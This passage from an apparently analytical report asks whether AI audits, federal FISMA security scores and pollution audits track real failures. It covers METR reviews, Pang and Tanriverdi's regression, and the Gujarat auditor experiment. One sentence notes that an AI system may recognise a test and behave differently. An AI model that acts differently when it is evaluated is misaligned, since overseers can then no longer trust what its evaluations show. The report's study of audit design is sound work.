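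All 30 answers from the top executive showed governance value, compared with 18 from the line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system's owner. At the benefits agency with the claims queues, the person who first notices that handwritten letters keep coming back might write an excellent monitoring plan but have no power to make the vendor undo its March update.

This is evidence about what one language model writes, graded by another language model. The tiny p-values in the paper apply to repeated outputs of the simulation and don't measure how often real lenders fail. Part of the result also follows from the rubric, which requires a link to someone with authority and so strongly favors the character who already has it. Simons and Broniatowski warn against concluding that executives reason better, and they limit their claims to the simulated answers. The characters were also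 unusually well informed about who was responsible for what, which real employees often don't know.

Authority alone doesn't explain the difference between the two systems. Answers about the AI assistant showed governance value about as often as answers about the scoring model (30 of 60 against 27), but plausible risk reduction far less often (5 against 17). This may be because the scoring model has obvious things to adjust, such as thresholds. An assistant's risks depend more on how staff use its suggestions, which a review of the model's documents could easily overlook. Researchers could test this hypothesis in real organisations by tracing a sample of reported problems from the first warning to the final decision.

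### Do good scores go with fewer incidents?

No published study appears to relate AI governance scores, certifications or audit results to later incidents. The three tests need different data, and the data for testing prediction are the hardest to find.

The available results hardly vary. In all five METR reviews described here, from the 2025 pilot to November 2026, the reviewers agreed that the risk they examined was low or very low. Their reasoning differs in important ways, but we can't tell from five similar verdicts on one company whether worse verdicts are associated with more incidents. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally tells the public only that an organisation passed. New York's audits contain numbers, but employers post them on their own websites, and the public can't identify the covered employers that posted none.

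METR has started to collect evidence that might become comparable. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four-week window. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of whole companies more promising than a review at each model release. Repeated assessments with consistent criteria would produce a record over time, but four companies would still be too few for a statistical comparison.

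A rough calculation gives an idea of the numbers needed. Suppose that 5 per cent of systems with poor audit scores have a serious incident within a year, and 2.5 per cent of systems with good scores do. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of systems needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) / (0.05 − 0.025)² ≈ 900

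Even if good scores halve the risk, as in this invented example, a researcher would need around 1,800 systems with known scores and a year of reliable incident records, whereas Wright and colleagues found 18 audits.

Incident records are hard to interpret because companies that monitor well report more failures. Researchers also need to separate incidents that happened before a review from those that happened after it. METR's March review reasonably used the absence of major incidents as evidence, so its verdict would naturally agree with the incident record from those same weeks. That agreement would not be an independent test of the verdict.

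Auditors would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration, which roughly means that the same score implies the same chance of reoffending in every group.

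Invented numbers show how both sides can be right. Take two groups of 100 defendants, with 50 later reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffended | 48 | 12 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Did not reoffend, in total | 50 | 80 |

In each group, 60 per cent of the people flagged went on to reoffend, so an auditor checking calibration would pass the tool. But among people who did not reoffend, the tool wrongly flagged 64 per cent of the first group (32 of 50) and only 10 per cent of the second (8 of 80), so an auditor checking that error rate would fail it. A study that combined the two auditors' verdicts would mix two definitions of failure, and could hide the link between scores and incidents even if each auditor had measured accurately.

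The incidents of 2026 don't fill these gaps. Several happened at companies that had outside reviewers, but that doesn't show whether the reviews were useless or prevented other incidents. To find out, researchers would need to compare these companies with similar ones that had no reviews, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund independent studies of the quality of audits and auditors and publish the results. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Such a body could collect audit results in one place, which no one now does for AI.

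## Did US federal security scores track security incidents?

For the US government as a whole, security scores and incident counts have had no stable relationship. Officials changed both measures several times, which caused some of the largest shifts in the figures. In the only statistical study that compares scores with incidents agency by agency, higher scores went with fewer incidents of some types, but the evidence is weak.

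The scores exist because of the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which Congress revised in 2014. It requires every federal agency to run a security programme and have it independently evaluated each year. The agency's inspector general, an independent auditor inside the agency, does the evaluation or hires an outside firm.

### How agencies get their scores

In the 2000s a House of Representatives oversight committee turned the agencies' yearly results into school-style letter grades. The government as a whole reportedly went from a D for 2003 to a C for 2007. These grades are little help here, because the usual series of incident counts starts only in fiscal 2006. (A federal fiscal year ends in September of the year it is named after.)

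Agencies also report figures about themselves to OMB. An agency's chief information officer might report the share of computers that the agency scans for vulnerabilities, or the share of staff who log in with a smart card. In recent years OMB has converted these figures into points, with 100 for the best possible result on every measure.

Inspectors general long worked from a checklist, which Pang and Tanriverdi (2017) describe in *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* as having 91 items in ten areas. Items included whether the agency documented its procedures for changing software settings and whether it closed unneeded accounts. OMB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2016) explains that inspectors general assessed whether the parts of a security programme existed, while OMB used the agencies' own figures to assess quality and degree of implementation. The independent score therefore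 largely reflected whether safeguards existed on paper or in principle, rather than how widely agencies applied them.

From 2015 the inspectors general moved to a scale of five maturity levels, starting with continuous monitoring and later extending it to other areas. In 2016 they gave points in five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), with up to 20 points for each:

| Level | Rough meaning | Points per function, 2016 |
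|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Staff react to problems without a formal programme | 3 |
| 2. Defined | Policies exist, but staff apply them inconsistently | 7 |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Staff apply the policies across the agency | 13 |
| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency measures how well its safeguards work and acts on the results | 18 |
| 5. Optimised | The agency routinely adapts its safeguards as threats change | 20 |

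An agency with complete policies that it followed inconsistently would score 35 out of 100. The *FY 2016 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2016), written by OMB, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the inspectors general's council (CIGIE), treats Level 4 as effective. Under the original version of the scale, in DHS's *FY 2015 Inspector General Federal Information Security Modernization Act Reporting Metrics* (2015), an agency at Level 3 for processes and technology but Level 1 for people was at Level 1 overall.

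Inspectors general now assess 20 core measures every year and the rest at least every two years. They can also rate a programme below Level 4 as effective if they think the agency's circumstances justify it. For fiscal 2025, the EPA Office of Inspector General rated the Environmental Protection Agency effective, at Level 4 overall, despite finding deficiencies in its protection against data loss, its supply-chain controls and its staff training. The Small Business Administration fell short of effective that year because it did not apply its policies consistently, according to SBA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* report.

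### One agency, two very different scores

Agencies' self-reported scores and independent ratings can give opposite impressions. In fiscal 2023, 23 large civilian agencies averaged 87 out of 100 on their own figures, and none scored below 70, according to OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024). Inspectors general rated only eight large agencies effective that year. For the previous year, they found 15 of 23 civilian agencies' programmes ineffective, according to *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* reports that agencies and inspectors general also told GAO that some of the measures were not useful.

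The data for fiscal 2015 allow a closer comparison, because OMB published both kinds of score for the same 23 civilian agencies. A rank correlation shows how similar the order of the agencies is on two lists. It is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the lists are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agencies and d is the difference between an agency's two ranks. Comparing the inspectors general's scores with the share of hardware that each agency said it scanned for vulnerabilities gives:

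ρ = 1 − (6 × 1,316.5) / (23 × 528) ≈ 0.35

That correlation is weak, and with 23 agencies, chance alone would produce one at least as strong about one time in ten. It falls to about 0.06 if we use the share of hardware for which agencies said they could detect unauthorised devices. The Department of Transportation reported 99 per cent on that measure but got 48 out of 100 from its inspector general, while NASA reported 0 per cent and got 85.

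Some mismatch is reasonable, since each self-reported figure covers one capability and the inspector general's score covers ten areas. But no incident count could closely follow both rankings, so a claim about incidents and "FISMA scores" depends on which score it uses.

### Scores and incidents over time

The table gives selected fiscal years. The averages for inspectors general are unweighted means of the agency scores that OMB published.

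| Fiscal year | Reported incidents | Scores for the same year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5,503 | House letter grades still in use |
| 2013 | 60,753 | OMB compliance score 81%; inspectors general average 76 |
| 2014 | 69,851 | Inspectors general average 76 |
| 2015 | 77,183 | Inspectors general average 68, partly on the new scale |
| 2016 | 30,899 (new counting rules) | Points for maturity levels introduced |
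| 2017 | 35,277 | OMB rated 33 agencies as "managing risk" |
| 2018 | 31,107 | 62 agencies "managing risk" |
| 2019 | 28,581 | 72 "managing risk"; inspectors general rated 45 effective, 5 of them large |
| 2021 | 32,543 | 55 effective, 5 of them large |
| 2022 | 29,319 | 51 effective, 8 of them large |
| 2023 | 32,211 | 51 effective, 8 of them large; self-reported average 87 |

These totals are also uncertain. A commonly quoted figure for 2014 is 67,168, which matches the 1,121 per cent rise since 2006 that Pang and Tanriverdi cite, but OMB's later report gives 69,851. GovWin's *Federal Cybersecurity Incident Metrics Indicate Opportunities* notes that OMB also revised the 2022 total down from 30,659. Incidents rose in 2023 by 5 per cent against the original 2022 figure, or 10 per cent against the revised one.

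There is some evidence that agencies' scores improved before 2016 while incidents increased, and people who think the scores are worthless usually point to this period. In fiscal 2014, the average score for continuous monitoring rose from 81 to 92 per cent while incidents rose by 15 per cent, according to FCW's *A lackluster FISMA report card* (2015). A year later, inspectors general using a new maturity scale put 21 of 24 large agencies in its bottom two levels for continuous monitoring.

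But not every score was rising. Route Fifty's *Hoping higher FISMA scores mean more than compliance* reports that OMB's overall compliance score fell from 75 per cent in 2011 to 73 in 2012, then rose to 81 in 2013. The average of the inspectors general's independent scores stayed at 76 from 2012 to 2014, which was much of the period when incidents were rising fastest in absolute numbers. It then fell to 68, which OMB attributes partly to the new scale.

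The figures after 2016 can be read in the scores' favour. According to Security Magazine, OMB's report for 2019 said that the fall in incidents was correlated with the "continued maturation" of agencies' security programmes. Incidents did fall each year as the number of agencies "managing risk" rose from 33 to 62 to 72, but that correlation rests on only three years. OMB also cautioned that the decline in reported incidents did not mean the threat had receded. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of programmes that inspectors general rated effective rose from 45 to 55, and incidents rose by 14 per cent.

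The choice of starting point matters just as much within a single year. In its report on 2015, OMB argued that wider use of smart cards for logging in had reduced the incidents such cards might prevent. It cited a drop of about 16 per cent between the second quarter, when there were 7,450 of these incidents, and the fourth, when there were 6,314. But there were 6,390 in the first quarter, so the fall from the first quarter to the fourth was only about 1 per cent, even though card use had risen from 72 to 83 per cent. Violations of data-handling policy did fall by 16 per cent over the same three quarters, which is better evidence for the cards, though other security measures were also under way that summer.

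### What the government was counting

The largest change in the series was a drop from 77,183 incidents in 2015 to 30,899 in 2016, when reporting rules also changed. Agencies no longer had to report incidents that did not affect their operations, and Pang and Tanriverdi note that the government warned in its own report against comparing 2016 with earlier years. JD Supra's *OMB Publishes Report on Cybersecurity* quotes the new total as incidents that "led to the compromise of information or system functionality". The two totals therefore do not show whether security improved that year.

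The growth just before the change is also misleading. Annual incidents at large agencies rose by about 17,000 from 2013 to 2015, but all of that increase came from a category called "Other". It grew from about 5,600 incidents to 25,675, a third of the 2015 total, and most of its incidents in 2015 were attempts at access, including scans and probes of a network. Without "Other", the count was roughly 52,000 in 2013, 53,000 in 2014 and 49,000 in 2015. The 49,000 included 12,217 "non-cyber" incidents, such as lost paper records with personal information.

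The newer counts still mix trivial events with serious ones. In 2023 about 99 per cent of incidents fell into the lowest severity band, which OMB describes as "unsubstantiated or inconsequential". Agencies classed 11 as major, including one that exposed data on more than 2.8 million people. Depending on the severity we choose, we can get very different trends between 2022 and 2023:

| Incidents counted | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
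|---|---|---|---|
| All reported by federal agencies | 29,319 | 32,211 | up 10% |
| Above the lowest severity band | 492 | 379 | down 23% |
| Medium severity or worse | 1 | 31 | up thirtyfold |

The severity figures include a few reports from outside the federal executive branch. OMB warns that this system prioritizes incidents and can't show whether overall risk rose or fell.

Agencies told OMB that the rise in 2023 came mainly from improved detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they tracked incidents. Better detection can even hide an improvement in security. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts in one year, 10 per cent succeed, and the agency detects and reports 30 per cent of the successes. Five years later there are 20,000 attempts, 6 per cent succeed, and the agency detects 60 per cent:

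- earlier: 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 300 reported incidents
- later: 20,000 × 0.06 × 0.60 = 720 reported incidents

The agency's defences stop a larger share of attacks than before, but its reported incidents have more than doubled. Actual intrusions have also risen, from 1,000 to 1,200, because there were more attacks. A security score might reasonably go up in this case, and a rise or fall in reports wouldn't show whether the score was right.

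### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between agencies avoids some of these problems, because agencies in the same year face broadly similar reporting rules. It brings in another problem, size. In Pang and Tanriverdi's data, the number of incidents at a large agency ranges from 3 to 11,263 a year. The following invented example shows what that can do to a rank correlation:

| Agency | Score | Staff | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 staff |
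|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 25 |
| C | 60 | 10,000 | 400 | 40 |
| D | 50 | 2,000 | 100 | 50 |

Of any two of these agencies, the one with the higher score had more incidents (ρ = 1) but fewer incidents per 1,000 staff (ρ = −1). Dividing by staff numbers is only one way to adjust for differences between agencies. An agency with few employees may hold records on millions of people, and some agencies attract far more attackers than others.

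A fair test would also need scores from before the incidents, because an incident may change the scores that follow it. After hackers stole personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency reported that 99 per cent of its ordinary users logged in with smart cards, up from 0 the year before. Its record for 2015 therefore shows a serious breach alongside an excellent figure for card use, although much of the improvement was a response to the breach. A breach may also lower a score, if an inspector general who has just seen it marks the agency down.

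Finally, the outcome measure should not depend on the agency's own ability to notice incidents. One candidate is the number of findings from technical inspections of the government's most important systems by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In 2023 CISA carried out 37 inspections and recorded 349 findings, or 9.4 per inspection, about the same as in 2022. Unpatched software was the most common finding for the third year running. Over the same period, the number of large civilian agencies scoring above 90 on OMB's measures rose from 1 to 12.

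This hints that scores improved faster than the systems did, but the evidence is weak because CISA did not inspect a random sample and may have visited harder cases in 2023. Researchers could test the scores more directly with findings for each agency, adjusted for the type of system, than with incident counts.

### The study that tested the scores

OMB's reports for 2012 to 2015 list both security incidents and inspector general scores for individual large agencies. Pang and Tanriverdi used them mainly to answer a different question, whether old computer systems make agencies less secure. Some officials had argued that old systems are safer because few hackers know how they work.

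The study covers 24 agencies over four years, for 96 observations. Its regression in effect compares each agency with itself in other years, so permanent differences, such as an agency's mission, largely drop out. It also adjusts for changes that affected all agencies in a given year and for differences in budgets, staff numbers and security spending. The outcome is the logarithm of the number of incidents, so the results can be read as percentage changes. The paper's averages suggest that its incident total excludes the "Other" category, which removes much of the noise from scans and probes. The total still includes lost paper records.

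Agencies that had put a larger share of their IT spending over the previous five years into new systems, rather than maintaining old ones, had fewer incidents. The estimated coefficient was −0.052, so each extra percentage point in that share was associated with about 5 per cent fewer incidents (e^(−0.052) ≈ 0.95). For attacks that trick users, such as phishing, the figure was 9 per cent. *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization*, a later version of the work by Pang and Tanriverdi, gave an overall figure of 5.6 per cent.

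Modernisation spending is not a FISMA score, but the 2017 paper also tests the scores themselves. It adds two terms to the regression, one for the inspector general's score and one for the score multiplied by the modernisation share. One extra point on the score then changes the logarithm of incidents by:

b₁ + b₂ × modernisation share

The estimates for several types of incident were:

| Type of incident | b₁ | b₂ |
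|---|---|---|
| All types in the study | −0.008 (borderline) | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised access | −0.032 | 0.001 |
| Lost, stolen or confiscated equipment | −0.055 | 0.001 |
| Malicious software | −0.028 | 0.000 |
| Policy violations | +0.006 | 0.000 |

b₁ is the effect of a better score only for an agency that spends nothing on modernisation. In the data, the share spent on modernisation was never below 5 per cent and averaged 23 per cent. For equipment incidents at an agency with the average share, the effect is about −0.055 + 0.001 × 23 = −0.032, or about 3 per cent fewer incidents for each extra point on the score. Because b₂ is rounded, the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 4 per cent.

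The published figures leave open whether a higher score went with fewer incidents overall at a typical agency. A b₂ printed as 0.000 could be as high as 0.0005 before rounding, which would change −0.008 to roughly +0.003 at an average agency.

Pang and Tanriverdi interpret the pattern as a sign that good security management partly makes up for old systems, so scores matter most where modernisation has lagged. This is plausible, and the equipment result fits it. However, the test with scores estimates more than 40 quantities from 91 observations and looks at nine measures of incidents, so a few significant results could be due to chance. The scores also come from the same years as the incidents, so the study can't show that scores predicted incidents. The rise in policy violations with higher scores might reflect better detection or chance.

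One check in the paper avoids agencies' own reports by using breaches of personal information recorded by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that gathers them from news media, law enforcement and other public sources. Higher inspector general scores were again associated with fewer breaches, particularly deliberate ones, and the link was again weaker at agencies that spent more on modernisation. At the average level of spending, the link was less than half as strong as b₁ alone would suggest.

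This is probably the best evidence that the scores had some connection with real security failures. But the data contain only about one breach for every three years of an agency's record, so a handful of cases could change the result, and they omit breaches that never became public. No other published study appears to have tested FISMA scores against incidents in this way, and the maturity ratings that replaced the old checklist have not yet been tested similarly.

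## Why do reviews turn into paperwork, and what prevents it?

Reviews tend to turn into paperwork when a document is easier to produce than a working safeguard and nobody checks one against the other. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution control, because researchers can measure the air or water that a report describes. In an experiment in India, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent after researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and had other experts repeat some of the measurements.

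### Counting safeguards instead of testing them

A reviewer can establish in minutes whether an agency has a plan for handling incidents, but finding out whether the plan works takes much longer. Castro (2012), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained in *Improved Metrics Should be Primary Goal of FISMA Reform* that federal security audits mostly checked whether agencies had security measures in place, not whether the measures worked. For example, agencies reported the share of staff who had completed security training, which does not show what anyone learned. Castro thought this encouraged a "teach to the test" mentality.

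He did not want to abolish the audits. He thought agencies were better off than they had been ten years earlier, and that bad findings drew attention from Congress and forced agencies to deal with staffing and funding problems. But he wanted agencies to report performance, such as how long they took to install security patches, detect intrusions and respond to incidents.

An agency would find it harder to satisfy these measures with a document, but they can leave out problems that nobody detected. For example, the average time to detect an intrusion includes only detected intrusions, so an agency that misses the worst ones can still report an excellent average. Planting known faults would help reveal what the agency misses.

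Some officials defended FISMA and blamed the way agencies applied it. Karen Evans of OMB, quoted in O'Reilly's *The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA)*, said in 2008 that the work became "purely a paperwork exercise" if an agency did it just for compliance. Leo Scanlon, then head of information security at the National Archives, pointed out in Route Fifty's *Is 'fear the auditor' holding back real IT security?* that the law's opening paragraphs call for effective controls and oversight of risk.

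Scanlon is right about the law's text, but his account of what went wrong suggests that agencies were only partly to blame. Compliance was easier to measure, and audit reports gave Congress a simple way to grade agencies. Executives who had to answer for those grades wanted, as he put it, to "get the IG off my back". A law with even clearer aims would probably have produced much the same paperwork if Congress had graded agencies the same way.

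Reporting also takes time from repairs. Castro describes managers who see FISMA as a distraction from their real work, and says an agency may spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a security plan it never follows. He names no agency and counts no hours, so this is thin evidence that reporting delays repairs. The lost time would hurt small teams most. If the benefits agency has two engineers and the October audit occupies both for three weeks, work on the handwritten letters has to wait. Automated reporting could free some of that time, but Scanlon worried that agencies might simply automate compliance.

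### Hospitals with more security tools had more breaches

Counting safeguards can be a poor way to judge security, even when the safeguards are real. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They counted how many of about ten security technologies each hospital had, such as encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners, and matched the counts to 938 cases in which a publicly announced breach affected a hospital. Hospitals with more of these technologies were more likely to have a breach, and in 2005 each additional one was associated with roughly 40 per cent higher odds of a breach.

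Angst and colleagues' explanation is that some hospitals adopt technology symbolically, to look legitimate, while others adopt it substantively and build it into daily work. They could not observe this difference directly in their data, so they used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breaches developed over time, and labelled the group with steeply rising breaches "symbolic". Hospitals in the symbolic group were more often small, old, for-profit or faith-based, and less often teaching hospitals. The link between tools and breaches grew significantly stronger each year in this group, but not in the "substantive" group.

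The labels are partly circular, since the model used breaches to define the groups whose breaches the paper then compares. The published coefficients also complicate the story. The effect of one extra tool on the logarithm of the odds of a breach is a starting value plus a yearly change, so for 2013, eight years after the start, we get:

- symbolic: −0.12 + 0.06 × 8 = 0.36, or about 1.4 times the odds
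- substantive: 0.38 + 0.02 × 8 = 0.54, or about 1.7 times the odds

On these rounded figures, extra tools were associated with more breaches in both groups by 2013, and if anything the association was stronger in the substantive group. Hospitals with more tools may also have had more data worth stealing or noticed more breaches. The study also counted a breach at a health system as a breach at every hospital in it, which further weakens the evidence. The study is decent evidence that an inventory of safeguards doesn't measure security, but it doesn't establish that deeper adoption would have prevented the breaches.

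### Cities that reported their own air pollution

Self-attestation can easily turn a review into paperwork, because the person who fills in the form benefits from a good answer. An unusually clear measurement of this effect comes from China, where city officials used to report local air pollution to a central government that judged them partly on the results. The government then installed automatic monitors in different cities on different dates.

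In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used those dates to estimate how much officials had understated pollution. The study covered 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The researchers compared reported pollution just before and just after automation, a method called regression discontinuity. The air was unlikely to get much dirtier on the day the equipment changed, so a sudden jump in the figures probably reflects earlier under-reporting.

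Reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine airborne particles, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were accurate, the old figures had been about a quarter too low (1 − 1/1.35 ≈ 0.26). Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that residents had been taking too few precautions because they trusted the official numbers.

This strongly supports automatic data collection, at least where the alternative is an official's own word. It suggests that an AI regulator would learn more from a direct feed of error rates than from a vendor's quarterly statement about them. But automation removed only one opportunity to cheat. City bureaus still ran the stations, and some officials interfered with the air reaching the sensors by spraying water nearby or, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers.

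AI telemetry has a similar weakness. The vendor of the claims model probably also runs the model's logging, and could leave some requests out of the log without falsifying any entry.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audit

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the others:

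- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to cover proper measurements;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

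Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of collecting and analysing the samples. Auditors had probably invented some of their readings. For airborne dust, they reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, while repeat measurements put 59 per cent above it. The invented readings tended to fall just inside the limit, presumably because a very low figure would have looked suspicious:

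| Dust readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the repeat measurements. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance less often at plants under the new one. Their behaviour depended on the incentives, so changing the incentives could improve audits without replacing the firms with more skilled or more honest ones.

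About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Capping extreme readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, and Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. More honest audits therefore reduced pollution without much improving compliance, so a review programme judged by its pass rate would have seemed to achieve almost nothing.

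The experiment tested all the changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately. They also suspect that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, for instance, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats a few of their readings.

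### Preparing for a known date

In both halves of the Gujarat experiment, plants and auditors arranged visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters or run its boilers more gently for the day. Even under the new system, auditors reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the unannounced teams found. Staged good behaviour may explain part of that gap and continued misreporting the rest, but the study's data don't show how much each contributed.

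The benefits agency could do the same before its October audit by giving caseworkers extra time in September to read claims properly. It would be much harder to prepare for an auditor who picks a few past weeks at random and asks for the logs, though this works only if the agency still has them. Surprising an AI system is harder because it may recognise a test and behave differently, a weakness Anthropic acknowledges in its own risk report.

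### How local governments won over independent monitors

China later tried something close to the Gujarat remedy. In 2016 the central government took the air monitoring stations away from city bureaus and hired six private firms to run them. It assigned the firms to cities and paid them itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then began giving their assigned firm other business. The chance that a city had awarded its assigned firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

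After a city signed such a contract, its monitoring stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements did not change. Inspectors also took less action against air pollution from firms near the stations. By the paper's rough calculation, collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in cities with these contracts.

Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, raises two good objections. A city might hire the firm that already runs its national stations because it is convenient or cheap. And if polluters moved a few kilometres away from a station, the station would correctly record cleaner air while a satellite with 10-kilometre resolution would detect no difference. But such collusion does happen. In the city of Linfen in 2018, the authorities detained 16 people, including staff of the private operator, over tampering that had cut readings by 30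 to 50 per cent. Yang also notes that the reform made cheating more expensive, because a city now had to award a real contract for what it could once do for nothing.

Paying AI auditors centrally controls only the audit fee, so it won't guarantee their independence if the audited company can reward them in other ways. For example, a developer might buy consulting from the auditor's parent company or hire the auditor's staff.

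### Who should pay and license AI auditors?

The arrangements for AI mostly resemble Gujarat before the experiment. Under both the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act, developers can hire and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and observe a cooling-off period when moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialties. Some of this would be familiar in Gujarat:

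| Safeguard | Gujarat's old system | Proposals for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Required degrees; new certification every two years | Tiered accreditation |
| Limits on close ties | No more than three years running at one plant | Cooling-off periods; disclosure of financial ties |
| Penalty for bad audits | Loss of certification | Loss of accreditation or licence |
| Choice and payment | The plant | Usually the developer, though Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored |
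| Repeat measurements | No routine programme | Possible task for an overseer |

Gujarat's auditors were qualified, faced term limits and could lose their certificates, yet many still filed false readings. The threat of losing a certificate meant little because hardly anyone checked their work. Accreditation for AI auditors could fail in the same way.

An overseer might supply the missing checks. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It is modeled on the US board that oversees company auditors, which dates from 2002. Duflo and colleagues did not count that board's creation as a fundamental change in auditors' incentives. An AI overseer that only inspected auditors' files would be doing another document-based review. It would come closer to the Gujarat experiment if it repeated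 a random sample of the tests.

Random checks deter less in a small market, where each auditor has few clients. Suppose an overseer repeats one in five audits, chosen at random. An auditor with ten clients has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one repeat in a round (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), but an auditor with two clients has only a 36 per cent chance (1 − 0.8²). To raise that to 90 per cent, the overseer would have to repeat about two thirds of its audits. The accord has only six signatories, so the overseer might as well repeat every audit.

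Some AI findings also can't be checked by repeating them, as a pollution reading can. Two teams that run the same 500 claims through a model, or check whether a safety filter is on, should get similar answers, but they could disagree in good faith about whether the risk of catastrophe is low. The overseer could catch a false statement about the filter fairly easily, but could do much less about an overly generous judgement of the risk.

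Executives of audit firms have joined this debate, and they have a commercial interest in it. Desai, whose company sells AI assessments, objects that the accord does not define independence or specify how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm evaluates controls it helped a developer design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another interested party, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Rules of this kind would favour established firms, but Gujarat's audit prices support the point about undercutting.

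Even an independent auditor needs suitable criteria. Gujarat's regulations fixed the report's format and the pollutants to measure. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, points out that the accord, by contrast, lets AI companies define the scope of their own oversight. An honest auditor with a narrow assignment could truthfully report no problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, proposes independent standard-setting and independent audits rather than a regulator that the White House controls.

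Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would also require someone with authority over the companies. In Gujarat, the regulator approved the changes and had members on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. No current AI regime lets an official assign a developer's auditor. A legislature could create that power and fund the audits through a levy on developers. It would then have to decide whether auditors may sell those developers anything else. Fisman and colleagues speculate that China never banned such sales because a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the monitors. A ban could do even more harm in AI, where few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier developer and many of them may want it as a customer.

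## What happened when federal agencies moved to continuous monitoring?

Continuous monitoring helped some federal agencies find and repair known weaknesses faster than their occasional paper reviews had. But no published evaluation appears to show that it reduced intrusions, and auditors repeatedly found monitoring systems that missed equipment or delivered incomplete data.

Before a federal system can run, a senior official must grant it an authorization to operate, a formal decision that its security risk is acceptable. Agencies traditionally reassessed a system's controls for this authorization every three years, but these reviews went out of date quickly. When the State Department compared two full network scans taken 15 days apart, it found 150 to 200 significant software changes a week, or about 24,000 over three years.

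### How iPost graded embassies

State built its own monitoring software, iPost, which GAO's *Information Security* (2011) describes in detail. It worked in four steps:

1. Scanning tools and Microsoft management software checked Windows computers at embassies, consulates and domestic offices for known vulnerabilities, missing patches, wrong settings, old passwords and similar weaknesses.
2. iPost gave each weakness points, with more points for worse ones, and added them up for each computer.
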